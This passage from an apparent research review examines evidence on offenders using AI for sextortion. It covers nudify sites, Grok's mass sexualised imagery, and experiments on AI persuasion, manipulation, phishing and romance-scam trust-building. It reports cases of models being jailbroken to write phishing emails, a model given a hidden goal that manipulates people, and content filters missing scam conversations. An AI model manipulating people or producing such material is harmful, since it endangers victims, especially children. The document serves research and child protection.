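Forums show what offenders discuss among themselves, before any victim or company reports them. Users of the dark web forums that IWF monitors are enthusiastic about AI images. Popular threads about models for making CSAM have received tens of thousands of views, and users on one forum have thanked one prolific creator more than 3,000 times. But these users mostly want abuse images for their own sake, so their enthusiasm does not show that blackmailers have adopted the same tools.

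IWF also found that forum users seemed largely unwilling to use Grok, xAI's AI system, because they feared that generating CSAM on a major platform would lead to their arrest. If other offenders share this fear, the logs of major AI companies will mostly capture offenders who are careless or whose requests look harmless.

The evidence that offenders use AI to converse with targets is weaker. The cybercrime forum users quoted in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* saw a drawback to automating romance fraud because targets had become more suspicious. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the malicious users it banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Both accounts suggest gradual adoption, although models have since improved, which may have changed how useful offenders find them.

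Forum research also misses many of the people who commit financial sextortion. The Nigerian scammers AP and FRONTLINE interviewed had learned from friends, so their use of AI might never appear in a forum post.

### What is confirmed and what is inferred

The table gives the stage at which offenders used AI, or were said to have used it, and how firmly the source establishes this.

| Source or case | Stage | Evidence that offenders used AI |
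|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2023 | Image and threat | Inferred, from victims' reports |
| IWF, offender manual | Image and threat | Recommended by the author, with no proof of use |
| IWF, two videos | Image | Inferred by analysts, with no known demand |
| Desai, on Cybertip.ca | Image and threat | Inferred, from teenagers' reports |
| NCMEC, after a refusal | Image and threat | Inferred, on a basis NCMEC does not give |
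| RTÉ, Kentucky | Image and threat | Inferred, from the image |
| The Jerusalem Post, Tel Aviv | Image and threat | Alleged by prosecutors |
| IANS, Delhi | Image and threat | Alleged by police |
| eSafety | Contact and trust | Assumed, with no cases given |
| INTERPOL, global fraud | Contact, trust and image | Assumed, with no count of cases |
| INTERPOL, African emails | Threat | Assumed, and probably unnecessary |
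| OpenAI, fake dating agency | Contact, trust and payment | Confirmed, but in a scam without sextortion |
| OpenAI, second Cambodian network | Contact, trust and payment | Confirmed, but in scams without reported sextortion |

All the confirmed cases of offenders using AI involve scams, while the evidence from sextortion itself is inferred or alleged. One likely reason is that large chatbot companies publish misuse reports, but the operators of nudify tools have little incentive to reveal what their customers do.

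Together, the sextortion cases leave little doubt that some offenders use AI to fabricate images. Separate organisations in several countries describe the practice, and the tools are capable of it. It is less certain whether offenders use conversational agents for sextortion, but it would be surprising if none did, given how similar the work is to a romance scam.

### Why cases cannot show how common AI is

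Published cases of offenders using AI almost never come with the number of reports that someone checked for it, which is needed to estimate how common it is. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports of sextortion and confirms that AI was involved in 20. If its staff could check all 1,000, the true share is 2%. If they could check only 40, it might be closer to half.

Known cases probably understate how often offenders use AI. IWF's analysts record an image as AI-generated only when the source or metadata indicates it, and they say that they no longer see irregularities in new AI images apart from minor blurring. As the tools improve, the count may miss a larger share of fakes. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files labelled just over 11,000. More than 200,000 of the AI-related reports in 2025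 contained too little information to determine how anyone had used AI.

Police may miss it too. In INTERPOL's African survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

Other errors make AI look more common than it is. People may call any fake picture a deepfake, and officials may attribute a general rise in sextortion to the newest technology. News coverage can also lead readers to count the same evidence twice. For example, RTÉ's article about the Kentucky case repeats IWF's account of the offender manual, so a reader who counts articles would count the manual twice.

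These errors do not simply cancel out. Both kinds affect fabricated images, which are visible and make striking news stories. AI-written messages are much easier to miss. NCMEC's 2025 figures include more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, but just over 3,000 in a category for other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation. The gap could mean that offenders rarely use AI for conversation, or that such use is almost never detected.

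## Studies of image generators and fabricated nude images

Police and hotline cases show that some offenders fabricate images, but not how much AI helps them. That depends on how cheap and easy fakes have become to make compared with the alternatives, and on how well a fake works as a threat. Researchers have studied the supply of fakes much more than their effect on victims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI for blackmail and fabricated intimate images is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

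### Counting nudify tools and their visitors

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the most recent count, found 181 websites in March 2026 that could turn a photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month that winter.

The monthly total of 40 million is not a count of people who fabricate nude images. Someone who visits three of the sites probably counts three times. The list also includes face-swapping, clothes-changing and general editing sites that lack safeguards, and some of their visitors came for something harmless. The busiest site had more than 9 million visitors a month. By comparison, one of the nudify tools that journalists mention most often had about 2 million visits to its main site in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had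 another banner year*.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* gives a count of providers from May 2025. The Institute thinks the market has grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika counted 34.

| Count | Sites | Monthly traffic | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million | 0.7 million |
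| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million | 0.7 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, winter 2025–26 | 181 | 40.1 million | 0.2 million |

The number of sites rose fivefold between the first and last rows, but traffic rose by only two thirds. New sites may be dividing up an audience that is growing more slowly, or the latest search may have found more small sites. Researchers would have to follow the same sites and their replacements over time to measure growth properly.

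Most of the sites are open to children. Of the 163 that were accessible from the UK, two checked that users were adults, 61 only had them click a button saying they were, and 100 did neither. The lack of age checks matters most for sextortion by classmates and teenage partners.

Online discussion is a poor guide to how many people use the tools, because some of it is advertising. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudify sites and found that eight gave promoters up to 50% of the revenue from new customers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 1,543 of 17,386 users in six Reddit communities for sexual AI content had mentioned a commercial nudify app, and that users who discussed the apps were also likely to share referral codes.

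### Models that people share for free

People with more technical skill can run an image model on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available model variants, each adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making a variant took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

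Most of these variants would be of little use for sextortion. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the explicit variants in circulation overwhelmingly depict female celebrities. An offender who wants to threaten a 16-year-old boy is very unlikely to find a ready-made variant of him. The count by Hawkins and colleagues also predates May 2025, when the main hosting site banned models of real people, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

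Cui and colleagues also studied a forum where users ask others to fabricate sexual images for them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 fabricated images and videos, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, so the researchers describe a shift towards targeting ordinary people. But a site at the centre of the earlier work allowed only celebrities, which could account for much of the difference.

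The requests on this forum are better evidence. Requests for images of ordinary people outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one. Few of the people making them are likely to be blackmailers, because the results appear in public and a blackmailer needs an image that nobody else has seen.

### Tools for undressing women, and a crime against boys

Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined specialised in undressing women. Hawkins and colleagues studied 2,000 model variants in detail, and 96% of them depicted women. Yet the victims in reports of financial sextortion are overwhelmingly boys and men.

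Nudify tools may therefore add more to coercive sextortion, where more of the victims are girls and women, than to financial sextortion. Thorn's US survey does not show whether this is true, because it does not break down the share of victims who faced an AI fake by sex.

Gibson and colleagues recorded what the sites advertised and, for ethical reasons, uploaded no photos, so the marketing's focus on women does not prove that the tools fail on pictures of men. Researchers could test this without pictures of real people by using synthetic portraits of adult men and women and having independent judges rate how realistic the results look.

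### Cost, skill and time compared with editing by hand

People fabricated nude images long before AI. Gibson and colleagues trace the practice from faces cut out of magazines to photo-editing software. With that software, the result depended on the user's skill, which nudify sites make unnecessary.

It is less clear how much time image generators save, because Wyss and colleagues do not say how long manual editing takes. A skilled editor might need twenty minutes or a whole afternoon, and the uplift would be much larger if it took an afternoon.

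The evidence on price is better. At 19 of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, the cheapest paid plan cost an average of $0.31 per image, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The remaining site had people do the work and charged $20. Its staff also used AI tools, so $20 is only a rough estimate of the price of manual editing and may be too low.

At $20 per image, an offender who fabricated a nude of every target would probably lose money, while at $0.31 the cost hardly matters. The median payment in the CyberTipline reports that Thorn and NCMEC analysed was $100. To cover the cost of the images, one target in five would have to pay that amount at $20 per image, but only about one in 320 at $0.31. In the Australian survey, roughly 18% of the teenagers who received a financial demand sent anything of value, and most of those sent $50 or less.

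The price makes much less difference to a man who wants to control one woman, since he could already afford $20 or spend an evening editing a photo. A borrowed photo or a bluff costs nothing, so AI's advantage over them is that it makes the threat more convincing.

An offender without editing skills could also get someone else to make the fake. The forum that Cui and colleagues studied had been receiving such requests since before AI, when volunteers made the fakes with photo-editing software, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The number of volunteers limited how many fakes the forum could produce, and even now a small group makes much of the material. One user produced 780 items in the 41 days.

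Ding and Suresh cite a count of more than 1,700 paid services that make fakes to order. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for sexual AI content on a mainstream freelance site, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. Many of these sellers cater to people who sell content on subscription platforms, so their customers are not necessarily abusers. The growth suggests that some people still prefer to pay a person, even though automated tools are cheap.

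### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures measure

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. These included 3,443 videos, compared with 13 the year before. This is a major increase, although the percentage, 26,385%, is so high mainly because the starting number was so small.

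The first fully synthetic video the analysts saw was a series of jerky images, but realistic motion is now common. Scenes with several people still contain more errors, such as distorted limbs in the background. Some newer models can produce a likeness of a particular child from a single picture, without the extra training that earlier ones required.

In 2025, 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. This difference matters less for understanding blackmail than for understanding abuse material, because an extortionist needs a picture that a victim's friends might believe, and an extreme scene could be less believable than a simple nude.

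The analysts' count also misses most of the fabrication that affects children. Analysts search public websites and forums and receive reports, but an extortionist may send a fake only to the child it depicts. A study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That is about 150 times the 8,029 items the analysts counted, although the study counted children instead of files and included fakes that never appeared online.

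Report Remove provides more direct evidence about victims because children send it images themselves. Altered material appeared in 21% of its reports of nude or sexual imagery. That figure includes ordinary photo editing, and many of the children were not being blackmailed.

### Three million images from Grok

At the end of 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

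The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind this estimate. The group sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, and applied that share to the total. With such a large sample, chance could shift the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way.

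The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of uncertainty. It included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, so the 3 million images were not all nudes. The group also did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show people who do not exist, or users who uploaded pictures of themselves.

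The estimate of 23,338 images of minors is less precise because it must rest on about 101 sampled images, each representing about 231 in the total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and more safeguards followed on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came before 12 January. There were still over 33,000 such posts in February and over 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

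Users typically posted these requests publicly, under a woman's own photo. This was public humiliation rather than sextortion, and the images had little value for blackmail once they were public. The episode shows how many people will fabricate sexual images when a free tool is built into an app they already use. If even a small fraction of them turned to blackmail, there would be many new offenders, but none of these studies measures that fraction.

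### Fewer traces for investigators

Offenders could benefit from fabricated images even if the images were no cheaper or more frightening than the alternatives. Wyss and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that an offender who skips the courtship is harder to identify, partly because the offender uses fewer platforms. Each platform may hold different registration details and login records, which police can combine to find the account's owner.

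Using an AI service leaves new evidence, such as uploaded photos, payment records and software on the offender's device. This evidence can help convict a suspect, but police usually need to have a suspect before they can search a device or request the right records. It therefore usually can't replace the evidence that fabrication removes, which would have led police to a suspect.

The payment stage appears unchanged, so investigators can still trace payments in financial cases. If Wyss and colleagues are right about the rest, the loss of evidence would hinder investigations most in coercive cases involving strangers, where there may be no payment to trace.

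Nudify services may keep records that are useful to police. Gibson and colleagues found that 12 of their 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account, and that only one of the 17 sites where they could create an account offered a way to delete it. If a service kept the photos its customers uploaded, police could in principle ask which account had uploaded the victim's picture. Getting an answer could be difficult because many operators spread their businesses across several countries in ways that help them avoid enforcement.

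The paper bases its argument on invented scenarios, so it does not measure how many offenders now skip the conversation, how many fewer messages they send or whether police solve fewer cases. It also compares fabrication with a fairly slow form of sextortion. Before AI, many financial cases already moved from contact to threat within hours, and offenders who used a borrowed photo did not need the victim to send a picture. Compared with those cases, fabrication removes much less evidence.

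Police could test the argument with closed and unsolved cases from the same year. For each case, they would record whether the image was real, how many platforms and messages were involved, and whether they identified a suspect. They would have to analyze domestic offenders separately from those abroad, who are harder to find whether the image is real or fabricated.

### Whether people can tell an image is fake

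A fake's value to the offender depends partly on whether other people would believe it, and even trained analysts now struggle to tell fakes from real photographs. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation can often recognise an AI image only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. In a 2024 survey of one dark web forum, they judged 90% of the AI images realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs.

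Detection software also misses some fabricated images. Cui and colleagues ran a commercial detector on the forum images, then added their own detector for photos where only the clothing had changed. Their detector found 2,363 (15%) of the 15,902 images they eventually identified. The commercial detector had classed all 2,363 as real, probably because most of each picture was real.

These results do not show how often an ordinary viewer would be fooled. The analysts see material from people who take pride in making it, while an extortionist may use the cheapest tool. Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined offered free nude images, but blurred or watermarked them to encourage payment.

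A victim's friends and relatives also have information that analysts lack. They may recognise the holiday photo that was altered or notice a missing scar. But they may see the picture for only a few seconds on a phone, in a message from a stranger, with no reason to suspect AI. A good experiment would reproduce those conditions and test people who know the person depicted. It could use images of consenting adults and compare fakes from a nudify tool with manual edits and real photos.

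### Harm when people know the image is fake

Even viewers who know that a picture is fake may treat the person in it differently. Gibson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument that employers may reject women whose search results include fake sex videos. A manager could believe that a video is fake and still prefer a candidate without one.

In a Thorn survey cited in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 84% of teenagers and young adults said deepfake nudes harm the people depicted. One girl, whose classmates had fabricated nude images of her when she was 14, said the pictures brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as real ones, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. The Children's Commissioner for England heard from girls who had reduced their online presence to protect themselves.

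This is good evidence that fakes can hurt, but not that they hurt as much as real pictures on average. The survey question was about harm in general. The girl's classmates had already made and seen the images, whereas a victim of sextortion has to decide what to do while the harm is still a threat.

### Whether victims comply

The payments in the Delhi case and in the Canadian tipline's reports show that victims sometimes pay over a fake, but not how often they do. A survey could compare compliance between victims threatened with a fake and those threatened with a real image. Thorn's 2024 survey included only about 37 victims who reported an AI fake. If 7% of them had paid, as in the whole sample, only two or three people would have paid. To reliably detect a difference between payment rates of 7% and 14%, a study would need about 300 victims in each group. At the rates Thorn found, that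 would mean surveying nearly 10,000 young people.

Even then, the groups would differ in other ways. An offender may use a fake because a cautious teenager refused to send a real picture, and the same caution may make that teenager less likely to pay. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing a threat to volunteers and randomly varying whether the image is said to be real or fake. This would show how people think they would respond, but they might react differently to an actual threat.

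### More targets and weaker threats

Offenders can make a fake nude image of almost anybody, so fakes can be worth using even if each is a much weaker threat than a real image. Suppose an offender contacts 1,000 teenagers, persuades 50 of them to send a nude picture, and gets money from 10 of those 50, or 20%. Using fakes, he could threaten all 1,000, and he would still receive 10 payments if only 1% paid.

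The offender's income would be the same, but 950 more teenagers would have received a threat. A measure based on money lost would show no uplift, despite a very large increase in the number of frightened children. The real numbers could be better or worse for the offender. Sending 1,000 threats also gives people more chances to report the account, and a platform may close it before he reaches everyone.

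Using both real and fake pictures could be worse than using either alone. An offender could use real pictures where he had them and fakes for everybody else, adding weaker threats to the stronger ones. But if he already has more conversations than he can manage, time spent on fakes takes time away from victims who are more likely to pay.

### When a real picture might be fake

Widespread fakes could also weaken threats that use real images. If a boy's friends know that anyone can fabricate a nude photo, he can say that the one they received is AI-generated, and they may believe him. Researchers call this deniability the "liar's dividend". The Internet Watch Foundation discusses it as a danger in criminal trials, where an abuser could claim that real evidence is synthetic.

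The benefit is probably modest for now. A frightened 15-year-old may not think of this defence, or may not trust himself to lie convincingly to his parents. Denial would be more plausible for a boy who sent one picture to a stranger than for a woman whose former partner has videos, messages and friends who knew about the relationship.

Doubt about whether an image is real can also hurt victims. If a hotline worker or police officer mistakes a real image for a fake, they may conclude that no child was abused and give the case lower priority. The advice to "just say it's AI" could therefore help a teenager with his classmates, but he would need to tell investigators the truth.

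## Experiments with conversational agents

Offenders can threaten victims with fabricated images, and they could also use conversational agents to help start chats with strangers and persuade them to send pictures or pay. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on how well AI systems win people's trust and compliance, and in some, AI did better than people.

None of these experiments tested sextortion, and no published trial appears to have done so. Researchers cannot ethically use intimate images to blackmail adult volunteers, let alone teenagers.

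The studies most closely related to sextortion do not measure effects on victims. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that draws on sextortion research, tests language models, not the people who talk to them. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used AI on both sides of every conversation. *The Imitation Game* (2025), which gives sextortion as a prominent example of chat-based crime, put AI agents into conversations with real criminals, but the agents played the potential victims. In most cases, the criminals took the agent for a genuine user. So an agent can pass as human in this kind of chat, at least with someone who is hoping for a reply and has little reason to look for flaws, which may also be true of a lonely teenager.

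### A week with an AI partner and a human partner

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports the most relevant experiment, which simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For seven days, 22 adults chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some help from GPT-4o. Both partners followed the same general plan and kept the conversation platonic. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each.

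By the end of the week, participants trusted the agent more than the person (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app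 people preferred.

The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their regular work. The researchers acknowledge that a professional scammer with months of practice would probably have done better. The agent may also have outperformed the recruits partly because it had no other demands on its time, which makes it easier to be what one participant called "a very good listener". An offender would benefit from that availability as much as from charm.

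The study required people to keep talking, so it could not measure how many would have ignored the agent's first message. A few participants suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves they were not. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, and an agent built for the same experiment today would probably be more convincing.

### Building rapport in 15 minutes

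Many sextortion offenders spend less than a week on a victim. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested a timescale closer to that of these offenders. They had 492 university students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a stranger. Either other students or PaLM 2, an old Google model, had written the stranger's answers in advance.

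Participants felt closer to the AI than to the real students when the questions were personal and they thought the stranger was human. The AI seemed to achieve this by revealing more personal details, which belonged to characters it had invented. Telling participants that they were dealing with an AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it.

Using prepared answers made the comparison fair in one respect, but it was unrealistic because neither side could respond to what the participant had just written. A skilled manipulator does this well. The pairs were also of the same gender, and the study was about friendship, so the result may not extend to flirting.

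Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four conversational styles with three freely available models from Mistral and Meta. Chatbots instructed to draw out personal information obtained significantly more of it than an ordinary chatbot. A sympathetic style that offered something personal in return worked best, and people considered it almost as safe as the ordinary chatbot. The larger model also seemed to obtain more than the smaller ones.

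Personal details matter in sextortion because an offender who knows a boy's school and relatives can make a much more frightening threat. The study shows that a chatbot can extract these details. But because it compared one chatbot with another, it does not show whether a chatbot would get them better than an offender who simply asks or looks at the boy's public profile.

### Persuading people to change their minds or give money

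The largest experiments are about persuasion. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues summarized the research as showing that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested.

Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many more percentage points AI shifted opinions than each group did.

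| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment is more relevant to sextortion because it involved real money. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. The share who gave anything was only six percentage points higher, so larger donations accounted for much of the difference.

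#### Why the lead may disappear in sextortion

AI's lead in the opinion experiments came mostly from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

An agent that poses as a 16-year-old girl has the same limits, because nobody would believe that a teenager instantly wrote 300 words full of facts. Most of the measured lead over skilled people would therefore disappear in sextortion.

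A beginner could still gain a lot. The slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. If the same held for flirting, an agent that texted at a human pace would give an unskilled offender the abilities of an unusually persuasive person. That is far from certain, because the debaters had trained to argue about policy.

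#### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied influence that bypasses a person's judgement. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. (The company also used these methods in its safety reports on the model.)

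One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read information cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched sides.

| Topic | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
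| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

For the model instructed to manipulate, these figures correspond to odds ratios of 3.4, 2.1 and 1.4 relative to the cards. The effect on spending was smaller. After talking to that model, 62% of people put some of a bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. There was no clear difference in spending on health supplements.

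The cards are a weak baseline for sextortion, because an offender without AI would hold the conversation himself. The differences between topics are more informative. The same model, in nearly the same experiment, was very effective on investments but sometimes did worse than the cards on health. Results also differed between India and the other two countries on most measures. If success on one topic does not predict success on another, results about investment funds or charity may not apply to the sextortion of a frightened teenager.

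Appeals to fear and guilt, which sextortion depends on, were associated with less success in these experiments, possibly because the model turned to fear when a person was already resisting. The experiments' definition of manipulation also excludes coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices. The results therefore apply to tactics such as exaggerating the dangers of a policy, not to threats to send a boy's nude picture to his mother.

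The study also gives a reason to be careful with simulations like those in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies to real people about public policy, compared with 65% when another AI played the participant. Akbulut and colleagues think the real and simulated participants probably behaved differently. Their simulated tests could also use harsher instructions than would have been acceptable with people.

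### Phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information. It involves much less conversation than sextortion, but researchers have tested it for long enough to show how AI has improved relative to human experts.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of people clicked on links in emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using expert rules and 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found a click rate of 54% for both AI and human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. Having a person improve the AI's emails raised the rate only to 56%.

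The two studies used different emails, so they do not measure the rate of improvement precisely. But the 2024 result is an example of uplift that a success rate alone would not show. The AI fooled no more people than the experts, but it could write a personalised email with almost no human labour. Someone who could not hire an expert would gain both skill and time.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The emails came from several companies' models, which varied widely in how often they refused to write such emails.

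The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the AI's emails worked better than emails written by a scammer. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. Clicking a link is also very different from losing money, and even more different from sending an intimate picture.

### Voice calls and live video

A synthetic voice could help an offender whose target asks for proof that the person in the profile is real. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that made phone calls using GPT-4 Turbo and a synthetic voice. They asked 240 people to play a company secretary and answer three calls, one of which tried to obtain confidential information.

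The system succeeded with 52% of participants. Among those who had received no warning about confidential information, 77% gave it away, and 33% of those given the strongest warnings still did. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had more time to become suspicious or because those who resisted stayed on the line.

All the information was fictional, so participants had nothing of their own to lose. The experiment also had no human callers, so it doesn't measure uplift. Its most useful result for sextortion may be the effect of the warnings, because a boy who has heard about sextortion at school is a harder target than one who has not. This is a reason to include warnings in any future test.

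People are not very good at recognising synthetic voices. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners, who correctly identified 71% of fake recordings overall and 61% to 66% of those from the most convincing kinds of system. Listeners were almost as good at spotting fakes as in 2021, but they had become more suspicious of real voices, correctly identifying 64% of them, down from 73%. The listeners knew to expect fakes, which a teenager on a call usually does not.

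No experiment appears to have tested whether live face-swapping, which replaces a caller's face with another during a video call, makes people more trusting, though scammers evidently think it does. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 34 insiders from scam operations, held between late 2024 and 2025, and classes brief calls with a swapped face as routine, meaning that at least 75% reported them. Offenders could already make a recorded video look like a live webcam, so face-swapping adds most when the target asks the caller to do something unexpected.

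### What could carry over to financial sextortion

Romance scams can take weeks or months, but the first threat in financial sextortion often comes within a day. Many of these sextortion offenders therefore do not need an agent that is good at building deep trust.

The experiments are least helpful at the contact stage, because everyone in them had agreed to take part. The insider interviews are better evidence. All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily, and common uses included polishing messages and translating them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. Sextortion offenders already worked in several languages before chatbots became popular, but with better translation they could answer unexpected questions without giving themselves away.

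At the trust stage, work by Kleinert and colleagues suggests that AI can create some closeness within 15 minutes. But its advantage came from deeply personal conversation, which an offender who offers to swap nude pictures may not need. AI's ability to hold many chats at once could matter much more.

Suppose an offender can chat with ten boys in an evening, and one of them sends him a picture. An agent 50% more persuasive than he is would get him 1.5 pictures on average. An agent half as persuasive, but able to chat with 100 boys, would get him five. A test that scored each conversation separately would rate the second agent as worse than no AI.

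Blocked accounts and strangers who never reply would reduce this gain. Even in romance scams, using AI to run parallel chats was still at the pilot stage, and most of the insiders did not report doing it. Cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than AI. That comparison looks different for a student working alone, whose main constraint is time. The price of AI has also been falling.

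At the image stage, a conversational agent and an image generator partly replace each other. If the offender fabricates the picture and skips the courtship, as Wyss and colleagues describe, an agent's skill at winning trust does not matter. Adding the uplift from each tool would therefore count some victims twice.

No experiment covers the threat stage. An agent would probably add little to the first message, since offenders already copy and paste their threats. It could help more with the conversation that follows, when panicked victims plead, bargain or ask for time. In romance scams, bosses give the equivalent stage to their most skilled staff because it requires improvising and reading emotions carefully. It is unknown whether current models could do this.

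An AI company is also most likely to notice sextortion at the threat stage. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance scams, and none of them caught any, because the conversations were friendly. One filter caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain urgent threats. A company might therefore miss an agent that wins a boy's trust but detect one that blackmails him.

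Conclusions about the final stage, payment and further demands, are the most speculative. The donation experiment suggests that AI can get people to give more money than a professional can, but the donors were choosing how to spend a £1 bonus, while victims of sextortion pay out of fear.

### Why coercive sextortion may be different

Lasting trust matters more when an offender wants images or sexual acts. *My Parents Expectations Were Overwhelming* (2026), an interview study of online dating scams against minors in Iran, describes scammers who built an emotional bond and then used it to make demands. One girl said a scammer first asked for a photo without her hijab and later pressured her for nude pictures.

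The week-long chat experiment more closely matches this kind of offence. An agent that people trust more than a human partner after seven days could plausibly help a stranger who grooms victims over weeks. But the researchers kept every conversation platonic and only asked participants to install an app. Nobody has tested whether people who trust an agent would also send it an intimate picture, and the companies' models may refuse to generate the sexual parts of such a conversation.

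Offenders would also have to maintain the victim's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One persuasive conversation is therefore unlikely to give an offender lasting influence over someone. Daily contact might, and an agent can provide it cheaply. Once the offender has a compromising image, they can rely on threats instead of trust.

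A conversational agent would be of little use to former partners who already have the victim's pictures. Strangers who enjoy controlling children may not want software to do the talking.

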